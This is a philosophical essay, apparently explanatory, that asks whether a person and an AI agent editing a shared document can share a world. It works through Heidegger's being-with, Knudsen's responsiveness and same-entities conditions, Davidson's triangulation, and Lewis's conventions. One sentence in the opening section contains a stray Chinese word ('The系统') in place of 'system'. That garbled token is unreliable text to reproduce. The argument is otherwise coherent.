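# Whether humans and AI systems can share a world, and how that could be tested

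## What does it mean to share a world?

To share a world with someone is to deal with things as things they can deal with too. The idea comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that human beings never have a world to themselves. In *Heidegger's Social Ontology* (2022), the Aarhus philosopher Nicolai Knudsen reconstructs that argument and sets out conditions for two parties to share a world. Both wrote about people, who mostly take this sharing for granted when they work together. It is less obvious whether a person and an AI system can share a world.

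Suppose a person and an AI agent are editing the same grant proposal, which is a few pages long. The agent runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model answers a request by producing text piece by piece. The系统 counts as an agent because it can also open files, change them, check the result and choose its next step towards a goal that somebody gave it. The person reads to the third page and writes "move that paragraph up".

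For this to go well, the person and the agent must be dealing with the same paragraph. Access to the same file doesn't guarantee this, because the file holds a string of characters, and nothing in the string determines which part "that" refers to. The person may mean the paragraph on her screen, and the agent may have no information about her screen. Or she may mean the one they argued over ten minutes ago. The agent may also be working from a copy it read before her last edit. "Up" is ambiguous too, since it could mean up one place or up to the top.

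Moving the right characters doesn't show that the agent shares the paragraph with the writer. A keyboard macro with the right line numbers could have moved them too, and nobody would say that the macro and the writer had been dealing with a paragraph together. To her, the paragraph explains what the money is for and comes too late for a tired reviewer. She would object if the agent moved it but left behind the sentence that introduces it. If the agent treats the paragraph only as characters 4,112 to 4,690, she and the agent may share only the file.

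She also corrects their mistakes differently. If the macro moves the wrong lines, she changes the line numbers, but if the agent moves the wrong paragraph, she writes "no, the one about the budget", as she would to a colleague. She assumes that the right paragraph is there for the agent too, and that the agent only needs a clearer description to find it.

### Some terms

To *intend* something, in the philosophical sense, is to direct oneself at it in perception, thought, speech or action. This sense is unrelated to planning. An *entity* is anything a party can intend, such as the paragraph, the file, the reviewer, or the rule that proposals stay under five pages. *Conduct* is how a party treats the things around it, including what it takes them as. Translators of Heidegger call this "comportment", which *Heidegger on Being-in-the-World* (Cerbone, 2026) explains as actively encountering something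 and making sense of it.

An assumption is *tacit* when a party acts on it without stating it or attending to it. Knudsen (2022) uses the word "non-thematic", and *What Is Social Ontology?*, the first chapter of his book, gives a way to distinguish tacit understanding from the bodily processes that merely keep a person functioning. Someone hammering boards over his windows before a storm attends to the hammer. If the nails turn out too short, or he sees through the window that the storm has passed, his attention shifts to the nails or the storm, so he must have had some grasp of them all along. A mild stroke would also disrupt the hammering, but he need not become aware of the process that failed in his brain. The assumption made by the person with the proposal, that the agent had the same paragraph in view, is tacit by this test because she notices it only when the agent moves a different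 one.

Sharing a world is easy to confuse with the better-studied *joint attention*, in which two parties attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is attending to it. Knudsen regards sharing a world as more basic, because it requires only that the parties be able to intend the same entities. Joint attention is one way of using that ability. For example, the person could leave the agent a note to tidy the budget paragraph overnight and go to bed. She and the agent aren't jointly attending to the paragraph while she sleeps, but she has treated it as something the agent can find. Knudsen's own example of an unattended relation is two strangers sitting next to each other on a bus.

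*Common ground* is what the parties to a conversation take each other to know and accept. It helps a lot in working out what "that" refers to, and two parties who have argued about the budget paragraph for ten minutes will have some. But strangers who have very little common ground can still return each other's dropped gloves. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what another party sees, believes or wants, and to predict its behaviour from that. An agent with some of this ability might guess that "that paragraph" means the one on the screen. It is harder to say whether two parties need theory of mind to share a world at all, and the answer depends on what one thinks a mind is.

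### What Heidegger means by "world"

Cerbone explains the four senses of "world" that Heidegger distinguished. The word can mean the sum of all things, a realm of objects of one kind (as in "the world of mathematics"), the setting in which somebody lives (such as a household or academic life), or what makes any such setting a world, which Heidegger called "worldhood". In the first sense, the person and the agent share a world automatically, but so do the person and her desk. Heidegger cared about the last two senses, in which being "in" a world means being involved in it. A person can be in business or in academia wherever her body is, which is different from the way water is in a glass.

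A web of uses and purposes holds such a setting together. The hammer makes sense as a hammer only to someone who already understands nails, boards, windows and storms. It is used to drive in nails, the nails are used to cover the windows, and the chain ends with someone to whom all this matters. In Knudsen's example, that is a man who wants to protect his family and be a good father. Knudsen calls the whole web a "relational whole of significance". It depends partly on things outside the man's mind, because hammering loses its point when the nails run out, whatever he thinks, and partly on his purposes, because the nails matter only in light of what he is trying to do.

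People see this significance in things from the start rather than adding it afterwards. In a 1919 lecture course, which Cerbone discusses, Heidegger asked his students to consider the lectern in front of them. They saw it immediately as the place where the lecturer stands, because they were already familiar with classrooms and universities. They did not first see a brown box and then conclude that it would do for lecturing. Similarly, the person sees the paragraph in the proposal as an explanation that comes too late, and she would have to make an effort to see it as 578 characters.

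Two parties can therefore be in the same place, or the same file, and have no world in common. Sharing a world also doesn't require having the same purposes. In the second chapter of *Heidegger's Social Ontology*, Knudsen treats it as basic to life with others that the same field of entities can enter into many different projects. The applicant wants the budget paragraph to persuade and a hostile reviewer wants to find the hole in it, but they are disagreeing about the same paragraph.

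The two commentators use the word "world" differently. Cerbone quotes Heidegger as reserving it for the many particular settings in which people live, while Knudsen gives most weight to the structure that all these settings have in common. If sharing a world meant belonging to one particular setting, the person and the agent would have to belong to something like the same office or profession. On Knudsen's reading the requirement is weaker, and people with no history, language or project in common can meet it. Cerbone's own examples make this plausible. A guest cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen finds the pans, though he opens more drawers than the owner would.

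### Being-with

*Dasein*, ordinary German for "existence", is Heidegger's word for the kind of being that humans have. Cerbone explains that a Dasein's own being is an issue for it, meaning that it can ask who it is, and it answers largely through what it does, such as teaching classes or raising children. *Being-with* is Heidegger's claim that Dasein always shares its world with others. *Being and Time* says that "the world of Dasein is a with-world". Wrathall (2021), in *Being-with (Mitsein)*, defines being-with as a relation to others that belongs to Dasein's structure even when nobody else is there. For example, when Cerbone drinks coffee alone, he still uses his mug as anyone would, and he never decided what counts as a mug.

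In his lectures between 1919 and 1924, Heidegger used "with-world" for a class of things that one comes across, such as parents, siblings and teachers, alongside a "surrounding world" of landscapes and cities. In 1925 he told his students that this had been "completely wrong". Knudsen describes the change as one from treating social life as a domain within the world to treating it as a dimension of the world. It would be easy to repeat the mistake with AI. People now come across AI agents, but they also come across printers, so coming across something is not enough to share a world with it. Sharing a world with an agent depends on whether the paragraph, the file and the deadline are there for the agent too, as things it can take up.

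Being-with relates Dasein to Dasein, so Heidegger's claim doesn't automatically extend to machines. Knudsen's conditions concern behaviour, assumptions and the capacity to intend things. We can at least ask whether an AI system meets them, though Knudsen himself considers only humans and animals. He calls Heidegger "an unrepentant Nazi" and sees a real connection between Heidegger's politics and his views on social life. He thinks readers should examine that connection instead of rejecting the philosophy.

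### Two minds in a room

Knudsen imagines two minds of the kind René Descartes described, together in a room. A Cartesian mind knows itself by looking inward, and it could have all the same thoughts even if the outside world were an illusion. Each can see the other's body but can't look into its mind, so each needs some special mental operation to get from the body it sees to a mind. Knudsen remarks that nobody has yet explained that operation. A Cartesian would naturally say that it is theory of mind.

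Dasein is what it is through its responses to what things invite it to do, or "solicit" from it, in Knudsen's term. A chair solicits one sort of response and a person another. The chair also solicits something different once somebody else is in the room, because now one might offer it. When two Dasein are in a room, each already understands the other as someone responding to the same chair and the same door. Neither needs a special operation to reach the other, because neither started out shut inside itself. *Being and Time* makes the same point when it says that we meet others through the world we are busy with, rather than by first inspecting ourselves and then inferring that there are other subjects.

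This argument shows what each picture of the mind commits one to, and it makes the Cartesian one look hard to accept, but it gives no independent evidence that people are like the second pair. There are also other options. Edmund Husserl, Edith Stein and Max Scheler held that we see pain in a face without inferring it, and they took this direct perception of another person to be the basic case. Knudsen replies that we can make sense of the other as a minded agent only by understanding him as responding to things that we both face. He calls this idea "triangulation", a word he borrows from Donald Davidson.

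The second picture has a practical advantage with an AI agent, because in a shared document there is no face to read and the person has to go by what the agent writes and what it does to the text. But Knudsen also admits that the details are missing on what exactly it is to respond to something as a fellow Dasein and not as something inert. One can leave that vague with chairs and colleagues, but an AI agent is not inert in the way a chair is, and it isn't obviously a fellow Dasein either.

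Knudsen's account sets two conditions for sharing a world. The responsiveness condition is that each party's conduct towards things responds to the other party. The same-entities condition is that each party tacitly assumes that the other can intend the same entities. The main rival account, pragmatic conventionalism, holds that a shared world consists of shared norms, conventions and practices. Knudsen attributes this view to the Heidegger scholars Hubert Dreyfus and Mark Okrent.

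## What are the two conditions, and what supports them?

Near the end of his first chapter, Knudsen states that an individual A shares the world with another individual B if and only if two conditions hold. First, A acts "in accordance with a whole of significance" (a web of uses and purposes) that is "responsive to the behaviour of B". Second, "A tacitly assumes B to be capable of intending the same entities as A". For A and B to share the world *symmetrically*, both conditions must also hold with A and B swapped.

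The conditions are easier to apply to a single entity, x:

- Responsiveness condition: how A treats x, including what A takes x as, depends on what B does with x.
- Same-entities condition: A tacitly assumes that B can intend x.

Suppose A and B are loading a van, and x is a cardboard box. B sets the box down very slowly. A then lifts it with both hands and stacks nothing on top of it, because she now thinks it holds something fragile. Her conduct towards the box responds to B. If B had only sneezed and made her jump, she would have reacted to B without seeing the box any differently, which isn't enough for the responsiveness condition.

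Knudsen's wording is a little broader than the version with x, because B can change what the box is to A without touching it, for instance by driving off with the van. His introduction says less technically that the other party's behaviour "has a stake, however small" in how one understands the world that occupies both. He deliberately leaves "responsive" vague. It covers both A watching B closely and A adjusting to B without noticing.

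A relies on the same-entities condition when she leaves the box in the hallway for B to bring, much as the writer left the agent a note about the budget paragraph. She needn't think that B knows what is inside or even that he will bring it. They also don't need the same kind of access to the box. If B is blind, he can still intend it by feeling its weight or talking about it.

Either condition can hold without the other. A smoke alarm changes how A treats the toaster, but she doesn't assume that the alarm can intend the toaster. She would assume that a stranger in the next street could intend the box, but nothing he is doing affects how she carries it. Knudsen thinks that people are always open to one another's behaviour, so if the stranger walked in and started helping, her conduct would begin to respond to him. For a particular pair, then, one can ask whether A's conduct already responds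 to B or would do so only in other circumstances.

Knudsen's definition requires only that A *assume* B can intend the same entities, whereas the introduction requires that both actually be able to. Suppose A is carrying a box, hears a voice in the next room say "careful with that one", and puts the box down gently. She later finds that the voice came from a radio play. She met both of the definition's conditions with respect to the voice, yet nobody there could intend her box, and it would be odd to say that she had shared a world with the radio.

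The symmetric version avoids most of this problem. It requires B to assume that A can intend the same entities as B. If B can't intend anything, there are no entities for B to make that assumption about. So A's mistake can support a claim of one-way sharing but not one of symmetric sharing. This matters for AI agents because people may assume more about an agent than is true of it.

Knudsen has other conditions that are easy to confuse with these. His book also contains a "jointness condition" and a "differentiation condition", which its index lists under holism, separately from world sharing. *Shared action* (Knudsen 2021) sets three conditions for people to do something together, such as painting a house. There must be several "ontologically similar" agents, they must form a collective, and they must be aware of what they are doing. Passengers minding their own business on a bus share a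 world but don't form a collective. The definition of sharing a world also doesn't list ontological similarity, so a person and an AI agent might meet it even if they could never act together in Knudsen's sense.

### One piece of chalk

Knudsen accepts *holism*, roughly the view that what an entity means depends on the whole world it belongs to. But people have different purposes and backgrounds, so these wholes differ. It can then seem that no two people ever deal with the same thing, and that each has only a private version of it. Knudsen's account has to solve this problem, which he takes up in his third chapter, *Holism and Relativism*.

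Heidegger's own example comes from his lectures of winter 1928/29, published in English as *Introduction to Philosophy*. The lectures include sections headed "Sameness" and "The same as common". He held up a piece of chalk and asked how several people could all intend it, or have it as the object of their awareness. The philosopher Joeri Schrijvers, who reviewed Knudsen's book, recounts the example. Everyone in the room is looking at the chalk, and each is aware, without attending to it, that the others are looking too. But they see it differently. For the lecturer the chalk is a tool for teaching, while the students hardly notice it because they are waiting for what he will teach with it. Knudsen comments that "even if we see things differently, we do not see different things".

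Knudsen concludes that strict similarity of conduct is "too demanding" a criterion for whether people intend the same object. Only the lecturer writes with the chalk. If the people in the room had to use it in the same way to intend the same chalk, he and the students would be dealing with different things, and it would be hard to explain how a student could warn him that the chalk was about to snap.

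Similar use isn't sufficient either. A lecturer in the next room may be writing in exactly the same way with another piece of chalk, but nobody would say that the two lecturers share one piece. It also isn't enough for there to be only one piece of chalk in the room, since a fly could land on it without using it as chalk.

The lecturer and the students all treat the chalk as something the others can take up too, perhaps in another way. The German verb for sharing, *teilen*, also means "to divide", and Heidegger uses both meanings. The people in the room share the chalk but are divided over what it is to them. Hannah Arendt, who studied with Heidegger, used the image of a table, which connects the people sitting around it and also keeps them apart.

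The chalk example is good evidence against treating similar use as a test, but it gives no direct reason to think that the lecturer's conduct must respond to the students. It is also an easy case, because everyone in the room had been to school. According to Schrijvers, Knudsen accepts that people raised in the same practices will intend objects in roughly similar ways. The lectern from Heidegger's 1919 course is a harder case if we imagine a visitor who has never seen a lecture room and might take it as something to hide behind.

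Knudsen holds that the visitor and the lecturer are still dealing with the same lectern. Each can see what the other does with it, and each can come to treat it as open to uses he didn't grow up with. What the lectern means depends on this continuing interaction as well as on the practices each brings to it. Knudsen therefore rejects the idea that different people live in different worlds. Responsiveness matters much more here than with the chalk, because they don't start with a shared use for the lectern.

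Two other examples from the 1928/29 lectures bear on the same-entities condition. In one, two hikers come round a bend and see a mountain range. They stand absorbed in the view, neither paying attention to the other. Heidegger held that they are still *with* one another, in a way that two boulders on the slope are not. If he is right, what connects them can't be a thought each is having about the other, so the assumption has to be tacit.

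In the other example, somebody finds a rare plant and tells nobody where it is. Heidegger argued that even this plant is not an entity that only one person has, because the finder is withholding it, and one can withhold only what others could in principle have. This is a strong argument because it shows that even a person trying hard not to share assumes that others could share what he has. His conduct also shows that he assumes this about other people but not about slugs, since he might build a fence to keep slugs off the plant but wouldn't keep its location secret from them.

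The argument for *shared action* is shorter. The basketball player Larry Bird reported that he would often pass the ball to a teammate and realise it only a moment later. Knudsen uses this example against theories on which every action comes from beliefs and desires that the agent has in mind. It also makes the idea of a tacit assumption easier to understand. Bird hadn't thought about whether his teammate could handle the ball, but the pass made sense only if he could.

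### Triangulation

Triangulation connects the two conditions. Davidson, an American philosopher, wanted to know what makes a thought or a word about one thing rather than another. Suppose a child says "dog" whenever a dog runs past. The dog, the light it reflects, the pattern on the child's retina and the signals in her brain are all links in the chain of causes that leads to the word. If we consider only the child, it is hard to say why the word is about the dog rather than some other link.

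An adult who also responds to the dog and notices the child's responses adds a second chain of causes. The two chains meet at the dog rather than at a retina, since each person has their own retinas. Davidson proposed that the word is about this common cause. The adult also makes it possible for the child to be wrong. If she says "dog" when a fox runs past and the adult doesn't, she can learn that things may not be what they seem. A creature that had always been alone could check its responses only against its own inclination to repeat them.

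Davidson's triangle requires language. He held that only creatures who communicate in words can have *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as belief whose content a sentence can express. Knudsen's version doesn't depend on words and is *pre-reflective*, meaning it operates before anybody thinks about it. As Schrijvers describes it, we adjust our understanding of objects in light of what other people do with them, and our understanding of other people in light of the objects they are dealing with.

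The box example shows both directions. When B lowers the box slowly, A learns that the contents are fragile. But if A packed it herself and knows that it holds pillows, she learns that B's back hurts. Nobody has to speak in either case. Knudsen, following Heidegger, holds that sharing a world goes "beyond the exchange of linguistic utterances" and comes before shared rules and routines. Heidegger spoke of an "originary, essential agreement" between human beings, by which he meant that they relate to entities in roughly the same basic way, not that they share opinions.

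Triangulation explains why Knudsen needs both conditions. A could treat B's slowness as a mere sign, as she treats the smoke alarm's noise. To take it as *care with the box*, she has to assume that the box is there for B too, which is the same-entities condition. If his care then changes how she handles the box, she meets the responsiveness condition.

Without language, though, two people can't tell each other what they mean or where the other has gone wrong. They have to rely on cruder corrections, such as B reaching over to steady the box, and it can stay unclear whether they are responding to the box, its weight or a loose corner. Knudsen can answer that people do manage to move furniture without discussing it, but he needs a fuller account of error than Davidson does. A text-based AI agent is almost the opposite case, because it exchanges a great deal of language with the user but shares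 few surroundings with them beyond some files.

### Does a thermostat share a world?

The most obvious complaint about the account is that it is too weak, because many simple devices respond to people. When B opens a window, a thermostat turns the heating on, so how it controls the boiler depends on what B does.

The thermostat is fairly easy to exclude. It responds to the temperature of the room, not to what B is doing with the window, and it would respond the same way if the wind had blown the window open. It also doesn't assume that there is a window for B.

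Knudsen's more general answer is that the definition requires A not only to depend on B but also to act within a whole of significance. For Knudsen, that takes a commitment to some project in which the agent can succeed or fail, as the man boarding up his windows can fail as a father. A thermostat has a target temperature but no such commitment, since only the people in the house want to be warm.

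A chess program is harder to dismiss, because it responds to what the opponent does with a particular bishop. A classic program also searches the moves the opponent could make next with the same pieces. It seems to have a built-in assumption, unstated during the game, that the opponent can act on the same entities it is acting on. It therefore appears to come close to meeting both conditions.

Knudsen's remarks on what a thing is suggest a reply. He writes that to call something a rook is also to say how one can have access to it as a rook and not just as a small piece of wood. Suppose two chess players replace a missing rook with a salt shaker. They treat it as a rook, but it is still a salt shaker to them, and they may use it when the food arrives. For the program, a rook is only whatever moves in a certain way on a grid of sixty-four squares. The program can't take it as anything else,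 and it has no reason of its own for playing. On this reply, the program's calculations have the form of the two conditions, but nothing in the game has significance for it.

I think the reply works, but it makes the account depend heavily on "significance", which the short statement of the conditions leaves out. If significance requires an agent whose own identity is at stake in what it does, as Knudsen's explanation suggests, then the definition may exclude AI systems before anyone has examined one. On a weaker reading, A only has to be able to take x in more than one way and connect it with other things. An AI agent that edits a proposal might satisfy only the weaker reading, so whether it can intend anything at all needs separate treatment.

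### Is the account circular?

Assuming that B can intend the *same* box requires A to already treat the box as one thing for both of them. But sharing a world was supposed to mean treating things that way, so the same-entities condition seems to presuppose what it should explain.

Knudsen is in an awkward position here, because in *Shared action* he makes a similar charge against other philosophers. Michael Bratman analyses shared intention in terms of individual intentions. Roughly, we intend to paint the house together if each of us intends that we paint it, we act on these intentions with plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between us. The objection is that I can't intend that *we paint the house* unless I already understand what we could do together. Bratman answers that "we paint the house" can be read neutrally, as an activity that people might carry out without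 a shared intention. Knudsen replies that this still doesn't explain how we are aware of what we can do together before we start planning.

Margaret Gilbert holds that a group forms when people express to one another that they are ready to commit jointly. Her critics say this leads to a regress, because communicating is already something people do together and so would need an earlier joint commitment, which would in turn need earlier communication.

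Knudsen could borrow Bratman's answer. The condition that A assumes B can intend x can be explained without the phrase "share a world", by saying that A treats the box as something B could find, pick up or ask about. The wording of the definition would then no longer be circular, though a critic may still suspect that the explanation implicitly relies on the idea of sharing a world.

His better answer is that he never set out to build social life from parts that aren't social. He argues that none of self, world and others is conceivable without the other two, and that none reduces to them. A definition of this kind can be circular and still informative. For example, it is hard to explain what a buyer is without mentioning sellers and sales, but we can say what each does and usually tell whether a sale has taken place. Circularity is a bigger problem for Bratman, who describes his account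 as "reductive in spirit".

It is still unclear how anyone gets into the circle. Ludwig raises a question of this kind about Davidson's argument in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*. If an individual alone can't have thoughts with any content, it isn't obvious that adding a second individual can help, since the second would have had the same problem. John McDowell similarly objected that Davidson's triangle seems to connect creatures who are already fully formed subjects.

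The philosopher Jeff Malpas, whose work Knudsen acknowledges as an influence, offers a solution. As Fergestad (2026) explains, Malpas holds that speakers become speakers, and behaviour becomes action, only through their interaction with each other and the world. On this view, triangulation concerns "the very being of content" and not just how we come to know what somebody means. Individuals become thinkers by interacting, so there are no already-formed thinkers to bring together.

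This is coherent, and it seems a fair description of infants, who grow up among people who are already interacting. But it leaves open how much interaction is needed and what kind. Two thermostats in one room affect each other all day without acquiring thoughts. So Knudsen can defend the definition by appealing to interdependence, but this gives us no way to tell when a newcomer, whether an infant or a machine, has begun to share a world.

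### Could an experiment test the account?

Knudsen describes what people share as a *transcendental* structure, meaning one that must be in place for anyone to experience things as things at all. He writes that it isn't "something empirical that can be measured" and expressed as an average or a shared norm. He takes it to apply to every human being, including someone who is alone. If so, no human experience could count against his claim, and researchers couldn't compare people who share a world with people who don't, because the second group would be empty.

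This objection holds against testing the universal claim, because no experiment could show that all human experience presupposes other people. That claim has to rest on arguments such as the one about the rare plant. But the definition with A and B concerns particular parties and can be false of them, since other things may lack a structure that is necessary for human beings. Knudsen applies the definition to human beings and animals and, following Heidegger, finds that the sharing goes only one way. If a dog can fail to meet the conditions, so can an AI agent.

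Knudsen's sentence about measurement is also narrower than it first seems. He is arguing against Dreyfus, who holds that what we share is our average way of dealing with things, and he denies that an average could capture what we share. He doesn't rule out behaviour as evidence about the two conditions. His own test for tacit understanding, the one with the short nails, depends on something going wrong, and an experimenter can make that happen deliberately.

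Each condition also leads to predictions that could fail. If A's conduct towards x responds to B, then changing only what B does with x should change how A treats x. If A tacitly assumes that B can intend x, A should do things that only make sense on that assumption, such as leaving x for B, hiding it from him or describing it better when he picks up the wrong thing.

A negative result would be more informative than a positive one. If B handles the box in many different ways and A always treats it the same, that is good evidence that her conduct doesn't respond to his. If her treatment does change, the result is harder to interpret, because a chess program also changes how it treats a bishop depending on what its opponent does. The experimenter would still have to find out whether A can take the box as anything else, and whether she treats B's behaviour only as a signal, like an alarm, or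 as someone's way of dealing with the same box.

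## Could a shared world simply be a set of shared conventions?

Knudsen's conditions concern how two parties respond to each other. But much of what lets colleagues deal with the same things comes from what they learned before they met. A new employee who borrows a stapler already knows which end to press, that he should give it back, and that he shouldn't staple through the signature on a contract. He and the stapler's owner both learned this long ago from other people, so he didn't have to work it out by watching the owner.

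### What one does

Pragmatic conventionalists hold that the shared world consists of this common stock of skills and norms. They build on Heidegger's discussion of *das Man*, which Knudsen translates as "the Anyone". The German word *man* means "one", as in "one doesn't do that in public", and the Anyone is this "one", who is nobody in particular. Koo (2016), in *Early Heidegger on Social Reality*, warns that the Anyone is not just a wish to fit in. Even a man who wears a yellow suit to a funeral to annoy his relatives has to know what one wears to funerals.

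Hubert Dreyfus puts the Anyone before the individual. Knudsen quotes him as saying that people must take over public skills and purposes, "presumably by imitation", before they can have any thoughts or activities. The purposes matter as much as the skills, since nobody can set out to be a good referee in a society without games. Knudsen turns this view into a definition to compare with his own: A and B share a world if and only if both conduct themselves towards entities in accordance with the same whole of significance, and a specific set of social practices provides them with that whole. Under this definition, A and B don't have to respond to each other or ever have met.

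On Mark Okrent's version of this view, people share a world when tools have typical and proper uses and different people's activities interlock. A waiter carries the plates and a diner eats from them, and each part makes sense because of the other. A lecturer writing on a board and students copying from it interlock in the same way. The fact that only the lecturer writes with the chalk would refute a view that required everybody to do the same thing with the same tool, but it doesn't count against Okrent's.

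Koo gives the fullest argument for putting norms first. To act in a situation, a person needs some grasp of what one can do in it. A shopper can browse, buy something, question the staff or ask for a refund, but moving into the shop with a mattress isn't among her options. Norms limit these options, and they are public in that many people understand them and no single shopper made them up. Koo argues that neither a person's own actions nor her dealings with other people could produce this understanding from nothing, because both make sense only to somebody who already has it. He concludes that being an individual agent depends on sharing a public understanding of norms, practices and roles.

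The argument is convincing about shops. Two people who had never heard of buying and selling couldn't invent the refund from their interaction alone. But the argument shows only that nobody creates all of this understanding at once. People can still create it gradually, as when someone asked for the first refund, with each exchange relying on the existing understanding and changing it slightly.

Conventionalists also disagree about whether sharing a world requires following its norms. Okrent writes that "I am with others insofar as my behavior is proper within my community", which seems to exclude the man in the yellow suit while he is wearing it. Koo requires only that a person draw on the public norms to make sense of the situation, whether or not he then obeys them. Koo's version is better, because the relatives could hardly take offence at the suit if the man did not share their world.

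Taylor Carman and John Haugeland disagree about what Dasein is. Carman takes the word to refer to an individual person, while Haugeland takes it to refer to a way of living, of which each person is a "case". Such a way of living is comparable to English, which is neither any one speaker nor the sum of its speakers, although it wouldn't exist without them. If Haugeland is right, two people who live in the same way share a world almost by definition. Knudsen objects that Heidegger tells us to address Dasein with a personal pronoun, and we don't address a way of living as "you". Knudsen doesn't simply side with Carman, though, because Heidegger elsewhere allows "we" as well as "I" and "you".

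### A telephone call

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the word "convention" a more exact meaning in *Convention* (1969), where he set out to explain how words could have their meanings by convention when nobody had ever met to agree on them. One of his examples came from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got the engaged tone, and if both waited, the call didn't resume. It didn't matter which of them rang, as long as the other waited.

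In the table, each person gets 1 if the call resumes and 0 if it doesn't. The first number in each cell is the original caller's payoff and the second is the receiver's.

| | Receiver waits | Receiver rings |
|---|---|---|
| **Caller rings** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Caller waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two good outcomes, and in each, neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium. The payoffs give no reason to prefer either one, so each person has to guess what the other will do.

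Suppose the caller thinks the receiver will ring with probability *p*. The call resumes only if exactly one of them rings, so the caller's expected payoff is 1 − *p* for ringing and *p* for waiting. Ringing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half. Two people with no idea what to expect might as well toss coins, and they would get through half the time. But suppose the original caller rang back in nine of the last ten cut-off calls. The caller may then put *p* at 0.1, which makes the expected payoff 0.9 for ringing and 0.1 for waiting. The receiver remembers the same history and waits. Their success gives the next pair an eleventh case to go by. In Oberlin, the residents did settle on having the original caller ring back.

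Lewis's full definition takes a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if and only if, in almost every instance of the situation:

- almost everyone conforms to it;
- almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform;
- almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- almost everyone prefers that any further person conform, given that almost everyone does;
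- there is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, to which almost everyone would prefer that any further person conform if almost everyone conformed to it.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the population. Koo explains that a fact is common knowledge between two people when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

The fifth clause separates conventions from other sensible habits. In Oberlin, the person receiving the call could just as well have been the one to ring back. Almost everybody eats and expects others to eat, but eating isn't a convention because no alternative would have served as well.

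### Which comes first, the person or the practice?

Lewis starts with individuals who have options, preferences and expectations, which together produce the patterns he calls conventions. Rousse, in *Heidegger, Sociality, and Human Agency*, would call this a "weak conception" of social life, because it builds the main features of agency into each individual mind and treats society as a collection of such minds. Rousse is criticizing Immanuel Kant and the contemporary Kantian Christine Korsgaard, but the description also fits Lewis's example of telephone users in Oberlin.

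Dreyfus reverses the order, holding that people become individuals with options and preferences only after they have taken over some practices. Rousse's example is a philosophy teacher, who understands herself as a teacher in handling books and chalk and in dealing with students, administrators and grades. The norms for how one reports a grade belong to the public world she works in. She can step back and reflect on them, but Rousse says people mostly do so when something has gone wrong.

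The two theories also treat precedent differently. For Lewis, the last ten calls are evidence about the eleventh, as if each person consulted them before choosing. Knudsen's treatment of the Anyone, as Schrijvers reports it, relies on what Haugeland calls the "weight of precedent". On this view, we keep doing what people have done because we have habits and memories, without having to calculate. This seems closer to how most people queue. Lewis can reply that the expectations he describes may also be tacit, and that they become noticeable when somebody pushes into the queue.

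Lewis's conventions face a harder problem as the basis for a shared world. Before the two people can coordinate, both must already understand the actions in the table's rows and columns, including what a telephone is and what counts as ringing back. Koo makes a similar criticism of the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela, who defines social practices as repeated collective actions that people perform for a shared reason, with each believing that the others share it. Koo objects that the parts of this definition fit together only for someone already familiar with the settings in which people act together. Lewis himself saw part of the difficulty. Any new situation resembles earlier ones in countless ways, so precedent can guide two people only if they notice the same resemblances.

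Conventions in Lewis's sense therefore presuppose that the players are dealing with the same things. This isn't a flaw in his theory, which he designed for a different purpose, but it means that only the deeper practices Dreyfus has in mind could *be* the shared world.

But Dreyfus's view raises the question of where practices come from. Knudsen complains that conventionalists explain the shared world by appealing to a society, when a theory of social life ought to explain how societies are possible. Dreyfus, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, answers that once we have explained a practice by saying that this is what one does, no more basic explanation is available. He could borrow Lewis's account of how regularities arise, but that account starts with people who already have expectations, and Dreyfus thinks such people come after the practices.

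The complaint is less damaging than it looks, because every explanation stops somewhere. Knudsen's stops at the claim that self, world and others depend on one another, and a conventionalist may fairly say that we can at least observe practices.

### The farmer, the visitor and the lectern

Knudsen's more serious objection is that conventionalism makes it impossible for people from different societies to deal with the same thing. He agrees with the conventionalists that what a person intends depends partly on other people, a view that philosophers call *social externalism*. Lafont (2005) sides with Dreyfus and Carman in holding that Heidegger's view of linguistic communication commits him to it. The dispute is over *how* it depends on them. In the summary of *Holism and Relativism*, Knudsen argues that relativism follows only if this dependence runs through social conventions. The argument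 has three steps:

1. What a person intends depends only on the practices she grew up with.
2. Two people from different societies may have grown up with no practices in common.
3. So there may be nothing that both of them can intend.

The conclusion is hard to believe, because travellers and their hosts can pass each other the bread. Heidegger's example of newcomers seeing a lectern is sharper. According to Philosophy Now's *Towards the Definition of Philosophy by Martin Heidegger*, he conceded that a farmer from the Black Forest or a man from Senegal would see the lectern "somewhat differently". The man from Senegal might take it for a shelter from arrows and stones, or might have no idea what to do with it. Even then, he would see it as a thing whose use he did not know.

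The visitor is a caricature, and Senegal already had schools in 1919. The imagined case is still useful, because someone can wonder what a thing is for only if they already take it to be for something. The visitor therefore has a world, despite being unfamiliar with the practice of lecturing.

The example less clearly proves that the visitor and the lecturer see the *same* lectern. Heidegger describes the scene from outside, and his description contains only one lectern. A relativist could still say that one lump of wood is present in two worlds, as a cover in one and a lectern in the other.

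The visitor's next encounter with the lecturer would be better evidence for Knudsen. Suppose the visitor is crouching behind the lectern when the lecturer walks up with his notes. The visitor sees that he is in the way, moves aside, and watches the lecturer put the notes on the sloping top. The lecturer may notice for the first time that the lectern would stop a stone. If they had been dealing with different things, the lecturer's approach would have given the visitor no reason to move. Knudsen relies on this continuing interaction, and the visitor could take part in it before anyone had told him what a lecture was.

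### Would more general practices be enough?

A conventionalist can plausibly deny the second step. The visitor has never seen a lecture, but he and the lecturer both know how one takes cover and how one makes way for somebody carrying something. Perhaps any two human societies share some practices of this general kind. Dreyfus leaves room for this idea when he suggests, in a passage Knudsen quotes, that we look for structures common to the world and to each of the smaller worlds within it.

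The reply works against the relativist conclusion, but it creates a problem for the conventionalist. Taking cover behind something solid isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because no alternative would have served as well. A fishing net doesn't stop stones in any society, and goats shelter behind walls without having a society in Dreyfus's sense. Dreyfus doesn't have to accept Lewis's definition, but if "practice" covers whatever human beings generally do, the definition of pragmatic conventionalism no longer refers to a *specific* set of practices. That leaves something close to the basic agreement between human beings that Heidegger described and Knudsen accepts.

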